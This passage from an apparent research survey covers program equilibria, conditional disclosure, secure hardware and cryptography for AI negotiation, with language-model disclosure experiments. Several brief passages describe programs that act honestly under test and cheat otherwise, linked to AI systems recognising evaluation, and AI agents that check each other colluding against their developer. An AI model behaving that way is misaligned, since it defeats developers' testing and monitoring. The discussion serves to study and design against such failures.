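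In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails if even one player can deviate without being detected. That player's program must defect in any pure equilibrium, so the other player does better by submitting a program that always defects than by cooperating and being exploited.

Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing, where one side can run the other's program but can't look inside it. Suppose a buyer's agent tries a seller's program on 1,000 sample negotiations. The seller can submit a program that behaves well on those 1,000 inputs and cheats on all others, and its test results will look the same as an honest program's. As with simulations, testing can deter cheating only if the program can't tell the real negotiation from a test. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

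An earlier model, in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), covers the case where only one player can commit and the other cannot tell some of that player's strategies apart. In one of its games, the committing player's strategies include a and b. The other player's best reply to b is A, which gives the committing player 6, and its best reply to a is B, which gives the committing player 2. If the other player can see a commitment to b, the committing player therefore gets 6. If the other player cannot tell a from b, it expects a, because a gives the committing player more against either reply (7 instead of 6 against A, and 2 instead of 0 against B). The other player then answers with B, so the committing player gets only 2 even after promising to play b.

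### Eight programs that can see each other fully

The theorem covers an extreme case. Duclaux and colleagues studied the cases between that extreme and full transparency by computing the equilibria of a Prisoner's Dilemma played by programs from a small library. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

| Program | What it does |
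|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always cooperates |
| DefectBot | always defects |
| TitForTatBot | does what the opponent would do against CooperateBot |
| DBot | does the opposite of what the opponent would do against DefectBot |
| OBot | cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
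| DupocBot | cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it |
| CupodBot | defects if it can prove that the opponent defects against it |

At full transparency, 21 extreme equilibria were found, in three groups. All other equilibria can be formed by mixing these corner points.

| Group | Extreme equilibria | What each player submits | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
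| Full cooperation | 16 | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) or EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Defection | 4 | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 0 | 0 |

DupocBot is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and it makes defection unprofitable. DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot but 0 against DupocBot, so if a player submits CooperateBot more than two thirds of the time and DupocBot otherwise, DefectBot averages more than the 2 that each player gets from mutual cooperation. OBot exploits TitForTatBot in the same way, which also limits how often a player can submit TitForTatBot in these equilibria.

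Duclaux and colleagues then asked which equilibrium a population of programs would reach. They used replicator dynamics, in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than the average become more common. All 1,000 simulations, each starting from a random mix of the eight programs, reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all survived. These three earn the same once the exploiters are gone, so selection does not then favour DupocBot over the other two, even though it protects them from exploiters.

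Changing the library of programs made little difference. The same three levels of cooperation appeared with seven, ten and twelve programs. All populations reached full cooperation with seven and twelve programs, and 97.5 percent did with ten. The ten-program library includes a program designed to defect against DupocBot and cooperate with nearly every other program, even DefectBot. DefectBot therefore scores 3 against this program and DupocBot scores 0, which makes it hard for DupocBot to spread when it is rare.

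### How clear the view must be

To model partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues gave each agent an uncertain belief about the other's program. The belief gives the most weight to the program actually submitted and less to programs that resemble it less. The researchers measured resemblance in two ways. In the behavioural version, two programs are similar if they take the same action against most of the library. In the code-based version, they are similar if few edits would turn one's code into the other's.

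They measure transparency by the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the view removes. Formally, let $B$ be an opponent drawn at random from $N$ programs and $S$ a program drawn from the resulting belief. The level of transparency is

$$t=1-\frac{H(B\mid S)}{\log_2 N},$$

where $H(B\mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. With eight programs there are 3 bits to learn, so a level of 0.48 means learning about 1.4 of them.

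The table shows the lowest level, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution α | Behavioural view | Code-based view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. No population did so below them, and nearly all ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were three narrow ranges in the behavioural version: 0.03 with α = 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 with α = 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 with α = 0.9. In these ranges, the populations kept cycling among four programs, and both sides cooperated in about a fifth of encounters.

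With a caution of 0.8, the jump at 0.48 comes from a single pairing, DupocBot against TitForTatBot. Under the model's definitions, two copies of TitForTatBot already cooperate at 0.47, but DupocBot can exploit TitForTatBot. DupocBot would cooperate if it could identify TitForTatBot, but it assigns slightly less than 80 percent probability to facing a program it would cooperate with, so it defects and earns 3. At 0.48 that probability passes 80 percent and DupocBot cooperates. No program in the library can then earn more than 2 against TitForTatBot, so two copies of TitForTatBot are in equilibrium. DupocBot doesn't cooperate with its own copies until about 0.58.

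This equilibrium also depends on transparency being incomplete. At a transparency of 0.48, OBot looks enough like DefectBot that TitForTatBot defects against it, whereas at full transparency TitForTatBot cooperates and OBot exploits it. More transparency can therefore undermine a particular cooperative equilibrium, though in these experiments another was always available at higher levels. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether players can always still sustain the same outcomes when transparency increases.

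The thresholds also depend on how the programs use what they see. The belief always gives the most weight to the right program, so a program that acted only on the most likely candidate would identify its opponent correctly at any level of visibility above zero. The programs in the experiment instead treat the blurred view as real uncertainty about their opponent. Their thresholds measure how much visibility such cautious programs need, and cooperation may be possible with less.

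Some of the results depend on an unsolved problem in logic. DupocBot's play against DBot and EBot depends on the length of the shortest proof that a search for proofs up to a given length will fail. The main results depend on the assumption that this proof is too long for DupocBot to find. If DupocBot could find it, about 96 percent of populations would still reach full cooperation at full transparency. With a blurred view, cooperation would still be stable at high transparency. But at the higher caution levels, cooperation would also appear at some low levels of transparency, vanish as transparency increased and then return, so there would be no single threshold.

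A hand-picked library of eight programs can show that cooperation is possible with a partial view and how it arises, but not how much transparency real agents need. An equilibrium here means only that no other program in the library does better. At full transparency, the result for two copies of DupocBot is much stronger, because no program of any kind can exploit DupocBot. The partial-transparency thresholds are established only for these eight programs, and adding closer imitations of the cooperative ones would probably raise them. The random starting mixes also give each program an eighth of the population on average, so they are a poor test of whether a few conditional cooperators could spread among defectors.

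Duclaux and colleagues' practical reason for studying these thresholds is to prevent some kinds of cooperation. If a developer uses one AI agent to check another, cooperation between the two means collusion against the developer. The researchers suggest that designers of such checks should control how much the agents can learn about each other.

### Seeing only a similarity score

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* limits what agents see further, to a single number that measures how different their policies are. In its main example, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it sees is at or below that threshold. This difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

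If both players choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold by a small amount $d$ so as to defect more often. The gap is now $d$, so its own agent cooperates with probability $1-2d$ and the other with probability $1-d$. In this game, a player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. Its average is therefore

$$3(1-d)+2d=3-d,$$

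which is less than the 3 it had before. Defecting more makes the two policies less alike, and the other agent responds by defecting more too.

Even a score that is only ever 0 or 1 can support every outcome that is better for each player than the harshest punishment the other can impose on it. Full source code allows the same set of outcomes. The proof uses a score that is 0 if both players submit the intended policies and 1 otherwise. The agents need to see only this score, but whoever computes it has to examine both policies. The paper suggests that a mediator might do this, or that agents might be able to see that the same code base produced both of them.

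A natural similarity score can also reduce the number of equilibria. In symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that under some conditions on the score, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. This would avoid some bargaining over how to divide the gains, though it helps less with a buyer and a seller, whose roles differ.

Learning to cooperate in this way is harder than the theory suggests. The paper also reports experiments in which two neural networks learned to play a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation gives each player −1 and full defection gives each −5. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other, and all 26 runs ended at or close to mutual defection. When each network first trained against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation.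 The average payoff was about −2.8, a little closer to full cooperation than to full defection.

Language models can respond to similarity scores without any such training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0 percent similarity and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Many of the cooperating models reasoned that a similar player would probably make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues formalise this by assuming that if one player changes its strategy, the other makes the same change with probability $b$. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is the only equilibrium if $b$ is above one half.

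That reasoning is controversial because one player's choice does not cause the other's. It also requires a score that measures the right thing. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from various sources, including random coin tosses and die rolls. Only two clearly treated the random scores differently. Even a genuine score can mislead, since two agents may agree on 95 percent of test questions and still differ in the one decision that matters. If an agent can cheat without lowering its score, its deviation is undetectable.

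### Visible commitments and hidden facts

These results are compatible with the case for conditional disclosure because the two concern different kinds of information. In the library experiments, cooperation generally becomes easier as programs see more of each other. The transparency map describes what agents can see of each other's commitments, and the players in that model have no private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton's folk theorem depends on withholding facts from anyone who deviates, but only types are hidden, and commitments are fully visible.

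Conditional disclosure needs both. In the war example, if country 1 could submit a lookalike device that attacks once the inspectors have reported, country 2's condition would not protect it, and a strong country 2 would again do better by fighting.

A partial view of country 1's policy is still enough for country 2 if every device that looks acceptable in that view would keep to the peaceful split and not attack. Country 1 can hide how it negotiates with other countries, or how it would respond to a different offer, as long as this has no effect on these actions. The amount of code an agent shows therefore matters less than whether the hidden part could change what the agent does in this interaction. For a neural network, that may be hard to establish without examining most of its parameters.

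An agent might prefer to choose which parts of its policy to show, and to show them only to agents that have made suitable commitments. But in the model of Duclaux and colleagues, a designer sets the transparency map before the players choose their programs. Duclaux and colleagues note that earlier work also treats transparency as fixed from outside.

*Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) comes closer by letting a player reveal part of its strategy to influence the other. In one example, player A chooses left or right, and player B then picks the final outcome. A is cautious and compares the worst possible result of each choice. If B reveals nothing, A goes right and B gets 2. If B truthfully commits to a particular choice after left, A's worst result from going left improves, so A goes left and B gets 3. But B's disclosure doesn't depend on any commitment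 by A.

No published work on program games appears to make the disclosure of a policy conditional on the other side's commitment, although economists may have studied something similar. In such a model, if each agent showed its policy only after seeing that the other's was acceptable, neither could go first. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices avoid this problem because they can respond to each other from the start. A neutral third party might also solve it by reading both policies and reporting only whether each meets the other's conditions, much as the similarity score reduces two policies to a single number.

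## Secure hardware that deletes disclosed information if no deal is reached

A machine could replace a neutral reader. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent place a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies work out what each agent's device would do and disclose, then report only those results to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

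The secure hardware would stop a player from learning its counterpart's type by running the counterpart's program on its own machine. The copies of the agents inside the hardware still learn everything, but they cannot pass it on to their owners.

### How a processor can act as the box

The closest existing technology is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor that runs known code and hides its data from the machine's owner. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the processor keeps all other software, including the operating system, out of the protected memory, and that many designs also encrypt that memory. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running. The processor signs a report on the machine's state with a key derived from a secret in the hardware, and the manufacturer's certificates show that the key is genuine.

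Suppose two firms have read a program for conducting negotiations and approve of it. Each waits for a signed report containing a fingerprint of that exact program before sending in its agent and its secrets. The program runs the agents, releases whatever they agreed to disclose and deletes the rest.

Attestation therefore helps an agent show that the code it has shared is the code that will run. But it helps only with what happens inside the TEE. A program there can't stop an army from moving, though it can control a payment if it already holds the funds.

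Attestation also doesn't show that the data fed into the program are true. An agent can examine a design or a formula inside the TEE and judge it on its merits. But a buyer who values some goods at 5 can still tell its agent that they are worth 1. A TEE doesn't provide the proof of such facts that conditional disclosure requires.

### Selling an invention without giving it away

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an old problem in the economics of innovation. An inventor seeking investment has to show the invention, but an investor who has seen it can use it without paying. In the paper's example, Pythagoras could not have explained his theorem to someone and then made them forget it if they didn't pay. A non-disclosure agreement helps only if the inventor can detect misuse and win in court. The paper cites research on 1,600 start-ups which found that many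 partnerships never form because the founders fear imitation.

In the model, an invention is worth ω, a number between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. The seller can realise a fraction α₀ of this value alone, while a buyer's investment would realise all of it. Without protection, the buyer would take whatever the seller showed it, so the seller shows nothing and gets α₀ω, and the buyer gets nothing. The protocol changes this in five steps.

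1. The seller learns the value of its invention.
2. Both sides decide whether to send agents into a TEE. If either refuses, the seller keeps the invention to itself.
3. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget. The seller gives its agent as much of the invention as the TEE can safely protect.
4. Inside the TEE, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent and they bargain. The buyer's agent makes an offer or leaves, and the seller's agent accepts the offer or leaves.
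5. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either leaves, or time runs out, it deletes everything.

The agents divide the value by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal:

$$\max_{u_S+u_B=\omega}\;(u_S-\alpha_0\omega)\,u_B .$$

This splits the extra value equally, so the seller ends up with a share

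$$\theta=\frac{1+\alpha_0}{2}$$

of the whole. Take an invention worth 0.8 whose seller could realise half of that alone. Without the protocol, the seller gets 0.4 and the buyer gets nothing. With it, they share the additional 0.4 equally, so the buyer pays 0.6 for an invention worth 0.8 and keeps 0.2.

Stephenson and colleagues prove that both sides prefer this to having no TEE. They call it the unique equilibrium, but strictly speaking there is another in which neither side uses the TEE, because a side that expects the other to refuse in step 2 loses nothing by refusing too.

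A bigger assumption is that both agents accept the same bargaining rule and know α₀. Choosing among possible divisions is the hardest practical problem for commitment devices, and the model assumes it is already solved. The seller also has a reason to exaggerate what it could do alone. If it persuaded the buyer's agent that α₀ was 0.6 instead of 0.5, the price would rise from 0.6 to 0.64. The buyer's agent can examine the invention inside the box, but it may not be able to examine the seller's prospects without the buyer.

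The buyer can try to gain an advantage by limiting its agent's budget. If the budget is only 0.45, the seller has to choose between 0.45 and the 0.4 it could make alone. Stephenson and colleagues reply that the seller can then reveal only part of the invention. If that part is worth 0.6, the bargaining rule sets a price of exactly 0.45, and the seller makes another 0.1 from the part it kept. The seller's total is 0.55, and the buyer gets 0.15, less than the 0.2 it would have had with a generous budget. Partial disclosure works only if the invention is useful in parts.

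The outcome of a negotiation can reveal information even if the contents are deleted. Either agent may leave for any reason, so a buyer could program its agent to leave if some fact about the secret is true and to accept otherwise. The buyer would then learn one yes-or-no fact from each negotiation. That is little information about a complicated invention, but it is enough to learn which of two places contains a weak point. The erasure rule in DiGiovanni and Clifton's box has the same problem if the owners can see that the box has erased itself. To prevent this, each side would have to check the other's agent before letting it in, so the box does not remove the need for visible commitments.

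### How valuable a secret the box can protect

TEEs are not perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several providers. Any $k$ of them can reconstruct it together, while fewer than $k$ learn nothing. Security then depends on whether $k$ providers would find it worthwhile to collude and steal the secret.

Let $p$ be the chance that a breach at one provider is detected, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $k$ breaches is detected is $1-(1-p)^k$. Each colluding provider gets $\omega/k$ if nobody notices and loses $C$ if somebody does. Stealing doesn't pay if

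$$(1-p)^k\,\frac{\omega}{k}\;\le\;\big(1-(1-p)^k\big)\,C,$$

so the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect is

$$\Phi=\frac{k\,\big(1-(1-p)^k\big)}{(1-p)^k}\,C .$$

(Stephenson and colleagues print $p^k$ in the inequality, which is the chance that every one of the breaches is detected, but their formula for the limit is this one.)

To estimate $C$, they assume the market for TEE services will bring in 15 billion dollars a year at a profit margin of 25 percent. Discounted at 10 percent a year, those profits are worth 37.5 billion dollars, or 7.5 billion for each of five providers. They also assume that a provider loses its full 7.5 billion if it is caught, and that $p$ is 0.5 percent.

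| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Largest protected value |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 0.5% | about $38 million |
| Any three of five, independent detection | 1.5% | about $340 million |
| Any three of five, larger conspiracies easier to spot | 4.4% | about $1 billion |

The last row, Stephenson and colleagues' own estimate, replaces the exponent $k$ with $k^2$ on the assumption that a conspiracy of three can fail in more ways than three separate thefts. This assumption triples the limit, and the other inputs are no more certain. The calculation also covers only thieves who have a cloud business to lose.

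If an invention is worth more than the limit, the seller can still reveal part of it. Suppose the limit in the example were 0.5. The seller would sell a part worth 0.5 for 0.375 and make 0.15 from the rest, for a total of 0.525, and the buyer would gain 0.125. Both would do worse than with full protection but better than with none.

### Agents that misjudge the price

Stephenson and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the buyer's agent. It tries to offer the agreed share θω but is off by a random amount, equally likely to be anywhere from −E to E. To limit the damage, the seller's agent rejects any offer below the agreed share, and the buyer's budget prevents its agent from paying more than the price of the best possible invention.

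If the seller's share is 60 percent, the buyer still profits on average as long as E is below 0.4 without the cap, or below 0.6 with it. In the example above, where the seller's share is 75 percent, these limits are 0.25 and about 0.29. A larger seller's share lowers both limits and makes the cap less helpful.

Stephenson and colleagues conclude that these safeguards preserve most of the gains from trade. This is hard to reconcile with their model, in which the seller's agent rejects even the smallest shortfall. Half of all errors are negative, so half of all deals fail no matter how accurate the buyer's agent is. Even if errors in the example never exceed 0.05, the buyer's average gain falls from 0.2 to less than 0.09.

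A more practical approach is for the buyer's agent to aim slightly high. If it aims for 0.65 instead of 0.6, its offer is never too low, so the deal always goes through. On average, the buyer then gets 0.15 and the seller gets 0.65. Stephenson and colleagues consider a small buffer like this, but only for very large errors, where it helps only if the seller's share is below one half.

The seller's agent can also err by disclosing too little, which lowers the price the seller receives but leaves the seller no worse off than not participating. The model assumes that all these errors are accidental. If one agent can talk the other into a bad price, the errors will consistently favor the more persuasive agent, and only the budget and the acceptance threshold will offer real protection.

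### Committing to forget

Unlike people, artificial agents can delete what they have learned. Schlegel and Sun (2025) study this option in *Conditional Recall* using an imaginary pill, X, that makes whoever takes it forget chosen facts but remember taking it.

Game theorists describe what a player knows with information sets, which group the situations that the player can't tell apart when it acts. They usually assume perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets what it knew or did. Schlegel and Sun add a move, taking X, that merges some of the player's later information sets and leaves payoffs unchanged. The other players see this move, and the player can't later recover what it has forgotten. The effect is the same whenever the player takes X, so a player can also commit in advance to forget something it hasn't yet learned. In their simplest example, one player chooses A or B, and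 a second player sees the choice and replies. If the second player takes X, it has to reply to A and B in the same way.

The main application is the sale of information. For example, a spy wants to sell a list of names to a foreign intelligence service, which won't pay without checking the list and has no reason to pay after reading it. With X, the service pays into escrow before reading the list. If it doesn't want the list, it takes X and gets its money back. If it does, the spy gets the money, and the service can insist that the spy take X as well, so that nobody else can buy the list.

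Forgetting protects the spy only if the service can't act on the names while it is checking them. A person who reads the list and later takes a pill to forget it has plenty of time to act on the names, but a copy of an agent inside a TEE can't, because the TEE cuts it off from the outside world until deletion.

Forgetting can also replace a promise about prices. Suppose a shop sells the same customer one item a day for two days. The customer values each item at the same amount, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the customer knows it. If the shop remembers the first day, a purchase shows that the customer will pay more. The customer anticipates this and holds back. In equilibrium, the shop charges 0.3 on the first day, and only customers with a value of at least 0.6 buy. The shop charges them 0.6 on the second day and everyone else 0.3, so it earns on average

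$$0.4\times(0.3+0.6)+0.3\times0.3=0.45 .$$

If the shop forgets the customer overnight, it charges 0.5 on both days. Customers have no reason to hide what they would pay, so half of them buy each day, and the shop earns 0.5 over the two days.

In this example, the shop gains, but the customer's average benefit over the two days falls from 0.325 to 0.25, and the two together lose 0.025. Schlegel and Sun give another case in which forgetting helps one side bargain. A buyer values a rug at 12,000 dollars and its seller values it at 2,000. If both can remember, each may pretend to be stubborn, which prolongs the haggling. If only the buyer can take the pill X, there is an equilibrium in which it does so, loses track of how long it has been haggling and keeps offering 4,000 dollars. The seller gives in, which avoids the delay but leaves the buyer with four fifths of the gains from trade.

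### Forgetting afterwards or committing beforehand

With conditional disclosure, an agent reveals a secret only after the other side commits. Secure hardware instead lets the other side's agent see the secret before any terms are agreed, but deletes what that agent learned unless both sides reach a deal.

| | Inspect, then delete | Disclose only after the other side has committed |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | a box that doesn't leak | a commitment that others can read and that really binds |
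| When the terms are set | after the agents have seen the facts | before anyone discloses |
| If there is no deal | the box deletes the secret | nobody has disclosed the secret |
| If there is a deal | the buyer can use what it receives however it likes | the device can rule out harmful uses |

Deletion makes it easier to find a deal. In the earlier example of a single sale, two devices with different price lists revealed nothing and lost the trade. Agents inside a box could see that a trade was worthwhile before they discussed the price. The Nash bargaining solution would then split each gain equally, as the first price list in that example did. The two sides would need to agree only on a rule for dividing the gains, not a complete list of prices. But they would still need a way to prove the cost and the value.

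Conditional disclosure is better suited than deletion to preventing harm after a deal. An investor who has bought a formula needs to remember it, so deletion can't stop the investor from reselling it or using it against the inventor. A device that bound the investor's later actions could prevent both, if one existed.

In some cases the box can make a promise unnecessary by releasing very little. Schlegel and Sun imagine generals who inspect each other's bases, negotiate and then forget what they saw. In the war example, the box could announce a division of the territory without revealing the weak point, so country 1 would have no target. But the box couldn't make country 1 keep to the division. Inspectors or sensors would also have to report only to the box.

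DiGiovanni and Clifton's box uses both methods, so it has both sets of requirements. The copies see everything, but only what the devices agree to disclose leaves the box, and the devices can make disclosure depend on each other's commitments.

### Who the parties still have to trust

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that their box needs no mediator or arbitrator, because the agents and their copies make all the strategic decisions and the box only provides security. No third party is needed to set the terms, but if the box is a TEE, the parties have to trust the company that made it.

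According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one manufacturer's TEE, users must trust that AMD built no backdoor into the chip, that it keeps its root keys safe, that its firmware has no exploitable flaws and that its key service issues genuine certificates. Sakurai notes that a TEE's manufacturer knows either the key that signs the attestation reports or the secret from which that key derives. The manufacturer could therefore vouch for a TEE that doesn't exist. The primer adds that the hardware protects the environment but not the program running in it, so a mistake in the code that deletes the secrets would defeat the arrangement.

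A chip manufacturer doesn't take part in the negotiation and has less reason than a hired mediator to care about any particular deal. That may be enough for two firms haggling over a licence to trust the hardware, but two governments on the verge of war may not be able to agree on whose chips to use.

It also matters who keeps the machine, because two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, let someone with physical access to a server extract secrets from current TEEs. According to Sakurai, on some systems such a person can also steal the signing key and forge attestation reports. Sakurai doesn't expect a hardware fix soon. Manufacturers had never promised protection against physical attacks of this kind. *AMD SEV-SNP* places physical attacks outside the design's scope, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia also excludes sophisticated physical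 attacks on its H100 chip.

The box therefore can't safely sit on the premises of either negotiating party. Someone both sides trust, such as a cloud company, has to guard it, and each side has to be able to check that the box is there. Ordinary attestation doesn't show who manages a machine. Sakurai proposes that the organisation guarding the box issue certificates for its own processors, which a visitor can compare with the attestation report. In Sakurai's tests, the check added only about five milliseconds, but the arrangement brings in a third party in addition to the manufacturer.

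Physical security is not always enough. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract a secret at the root of attestation from one generation of AMD server processors. An agent would need to know which processors are still secure and refuse to run on any others.

Nvidia also excludes attacks that only stop the machine from working. Whoever runs the server could switch it off after the buyer receives the invention but before the seller is paid. Stephenson and colleagues propose that a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, release the invention and the payment together.

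These attacks weaken the estimate of how valuable a secret TEEs can protect, because the estimate relies on providers fearing they will be caught. Someone who tampers with a machine in a private room is unlikely to be caught, and if the probability of being caught, $p$, is zero, the protected value is also zero. Until the hardware improves, TEEs look more suitable for protecting a price limit in an ordinary sale than a secret valuable enough to justify an expensive attack.

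### Replacing the hardware with cryptography

Cryptography could remove the need to trust a manufacturer. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention secure multi-party computation as one way to build their box. It lets several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing the data to each other. The parties work only with encrypted or scrambled pieces and combine them only for the final answer. Two agents could in principle compare one's cost with the other's value and learn nothing but the price.

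This is practical for a simple comparison but extremely slow for a large language model. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the first system to handle a model with 7 billion parameters took about five minutes to produce each token (roughly a word). At that speed, a 500-token reply would take almost two days. Most tests use only much smaller models, such as BERT. *FuseFSS* (2026) runs the large version of BERT on 128 tokens in about 3 seconds, but its two servers exchange 2.4 gigabytes of data and use up 37 gigabytes of keys prepared in advance. Both systems also assume that every party follows the protocol.

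Zero-knowledge proofs, by contrast, let one party show that a statement is true without revealing anything more. An agent could commit to a strategy and a type, then prove that its action came from applying that strategy to that type, while keeping both secret.

These proofs have recently become feasible for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets an AI company commit to a model and prove that a reply came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters, keeps the parameters hidden and processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what the model normally needs to read the same text. Solberg's own system takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, for models of around 30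 billion parameters, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Both systems prove statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, so an agent would have to run that version for the proof to apply.

A proof of this kind shows only what a model did in one case, but a counterpart needs to know what the model would do in other cases before it discloses anything. The proof also hides only the prover's own data. If a buyer's agent evaluates an invention, whoever runs the agent has to feed in the invention and can read it. A zero-knowledge proof that the agent did its job correctly wouldn't stop them from taking the idea.

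The seller could instead prove selected facts about the invention without showing it. Stephenson and colleagues point out that the buyer then has to know what to ask. A buyer who wants a forklift might ask only for proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, and end up with an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, merely learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped a rival programme.

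| | What stays hidden | What the other side can check | Cost with large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | the data inside, from the machine's owner | which program is running | a few percent if well configured |
| Multi-party computation | each party's data, from the others | nothing in the basic versions, which assume honest participation | minutes per token |
| Zero-knowledge proof | the prover's data, from everyone else | that a stated computation gave this result | about 70 to 90 times the normal running time |

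The low performance overhead of TEEs is well established. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4 to 8 percent loss in throughput on H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1 to 3 percent on newer chips, although standard software lost 30 to 40 percent without adjustment. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the field.

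The methods can be combined, but their drawbacks then add up. Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing a secret among several TEEs so that no single provider can read it. The agents, however, have to read the whole invention to judge its value. Either one machine reassembles the pieces for them, and a breach of that machine exposes everything, or the machines run the agents by multi-party computation, which takes minutes per token.

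## Experiments with language-model agents and with people

For conditional disclosure to work, agents must be able to tell whether they are protected, disclose if they are, and withhold if they aren't. A language model receives only text and cannot inspect the machine it runs on, so any evidence that it is inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) has to arrive as text.

In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten models respond to such evidence. Each model acted for an inventor in the kind of sale that Stephenson and colleagues propose. A buyer's agent asked for the full technical details of the invention, and the model wrote one reply. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (every proprietary detail disclosed).

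The researchers tested each model in four conditions, which differed in what they told it about its surroundings. In one condition, they told it that it was not in a TEE and that its messages might leak. In the other three, they told it that it was in a TEE that would delete everything if there was no deal. In two of these three, the model also had to call a tool to check that claim, and the check passed in one and failed in the other. Each model did five runs for each of ten inventions, which gave about 50 replies per condition and about 2,000 across all models and conditions.

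| Model | No TEE | TEE, no check | TEE, check passes | TEE, check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
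| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

Every model disclosed less after a failed check than after a passed one. Both conditions used identical instructions, so the difference comes from the tool's result alone.

It is less clear whether the models distinguished verified claims from unverified ones. On average, a passed check added only 0.02 to the effect of the claim. But seven models disclosed more after a passed check, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed far less. More than half of these two models' replies scored zero, and without them the average rises from 0.39 to 0.54. Their low scores seem more likely to come from trouble with the extra step of calling a tool than from deliberate distrust, though the experiment can't confirm this.

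Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. They also conclude that the models are partly gullible, because a bare claim made them disclose more. This seems a little harsh, since the claim was in the model's own instructions, which would normally come from its owner. A tool's result is also just text, and whoever controls the machine could fake it. Owners can avoid the problem by having ordinary software check the attestation report beforehand.

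Most of the models withheld private information fairly well without protection. A score of 0.3 means a reply names the general approach but describes it only vaguely. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 scored about 0.6, which means they disclosed most of the approach and some exact values. GPT-5.2 still scored 0.44 after a failed check.

The larger shortfall was in how much agents disclosed under protection. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the seller's agent should show as much as the TEE can safely protect, but only GPT-5.2 came close to showing everything. The experiment measured only the first reply, and an agent might reveal more as a negotiation goes on. It also involved no real TEE, no bargaining and no stakes. Bottazzi and Park point out that a real TEE would hide the replies from researchers too. In an earlier trial of theirs, language models playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and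 weaker alliances when they could negotiate in such a protected zone.

### What disclosure costs

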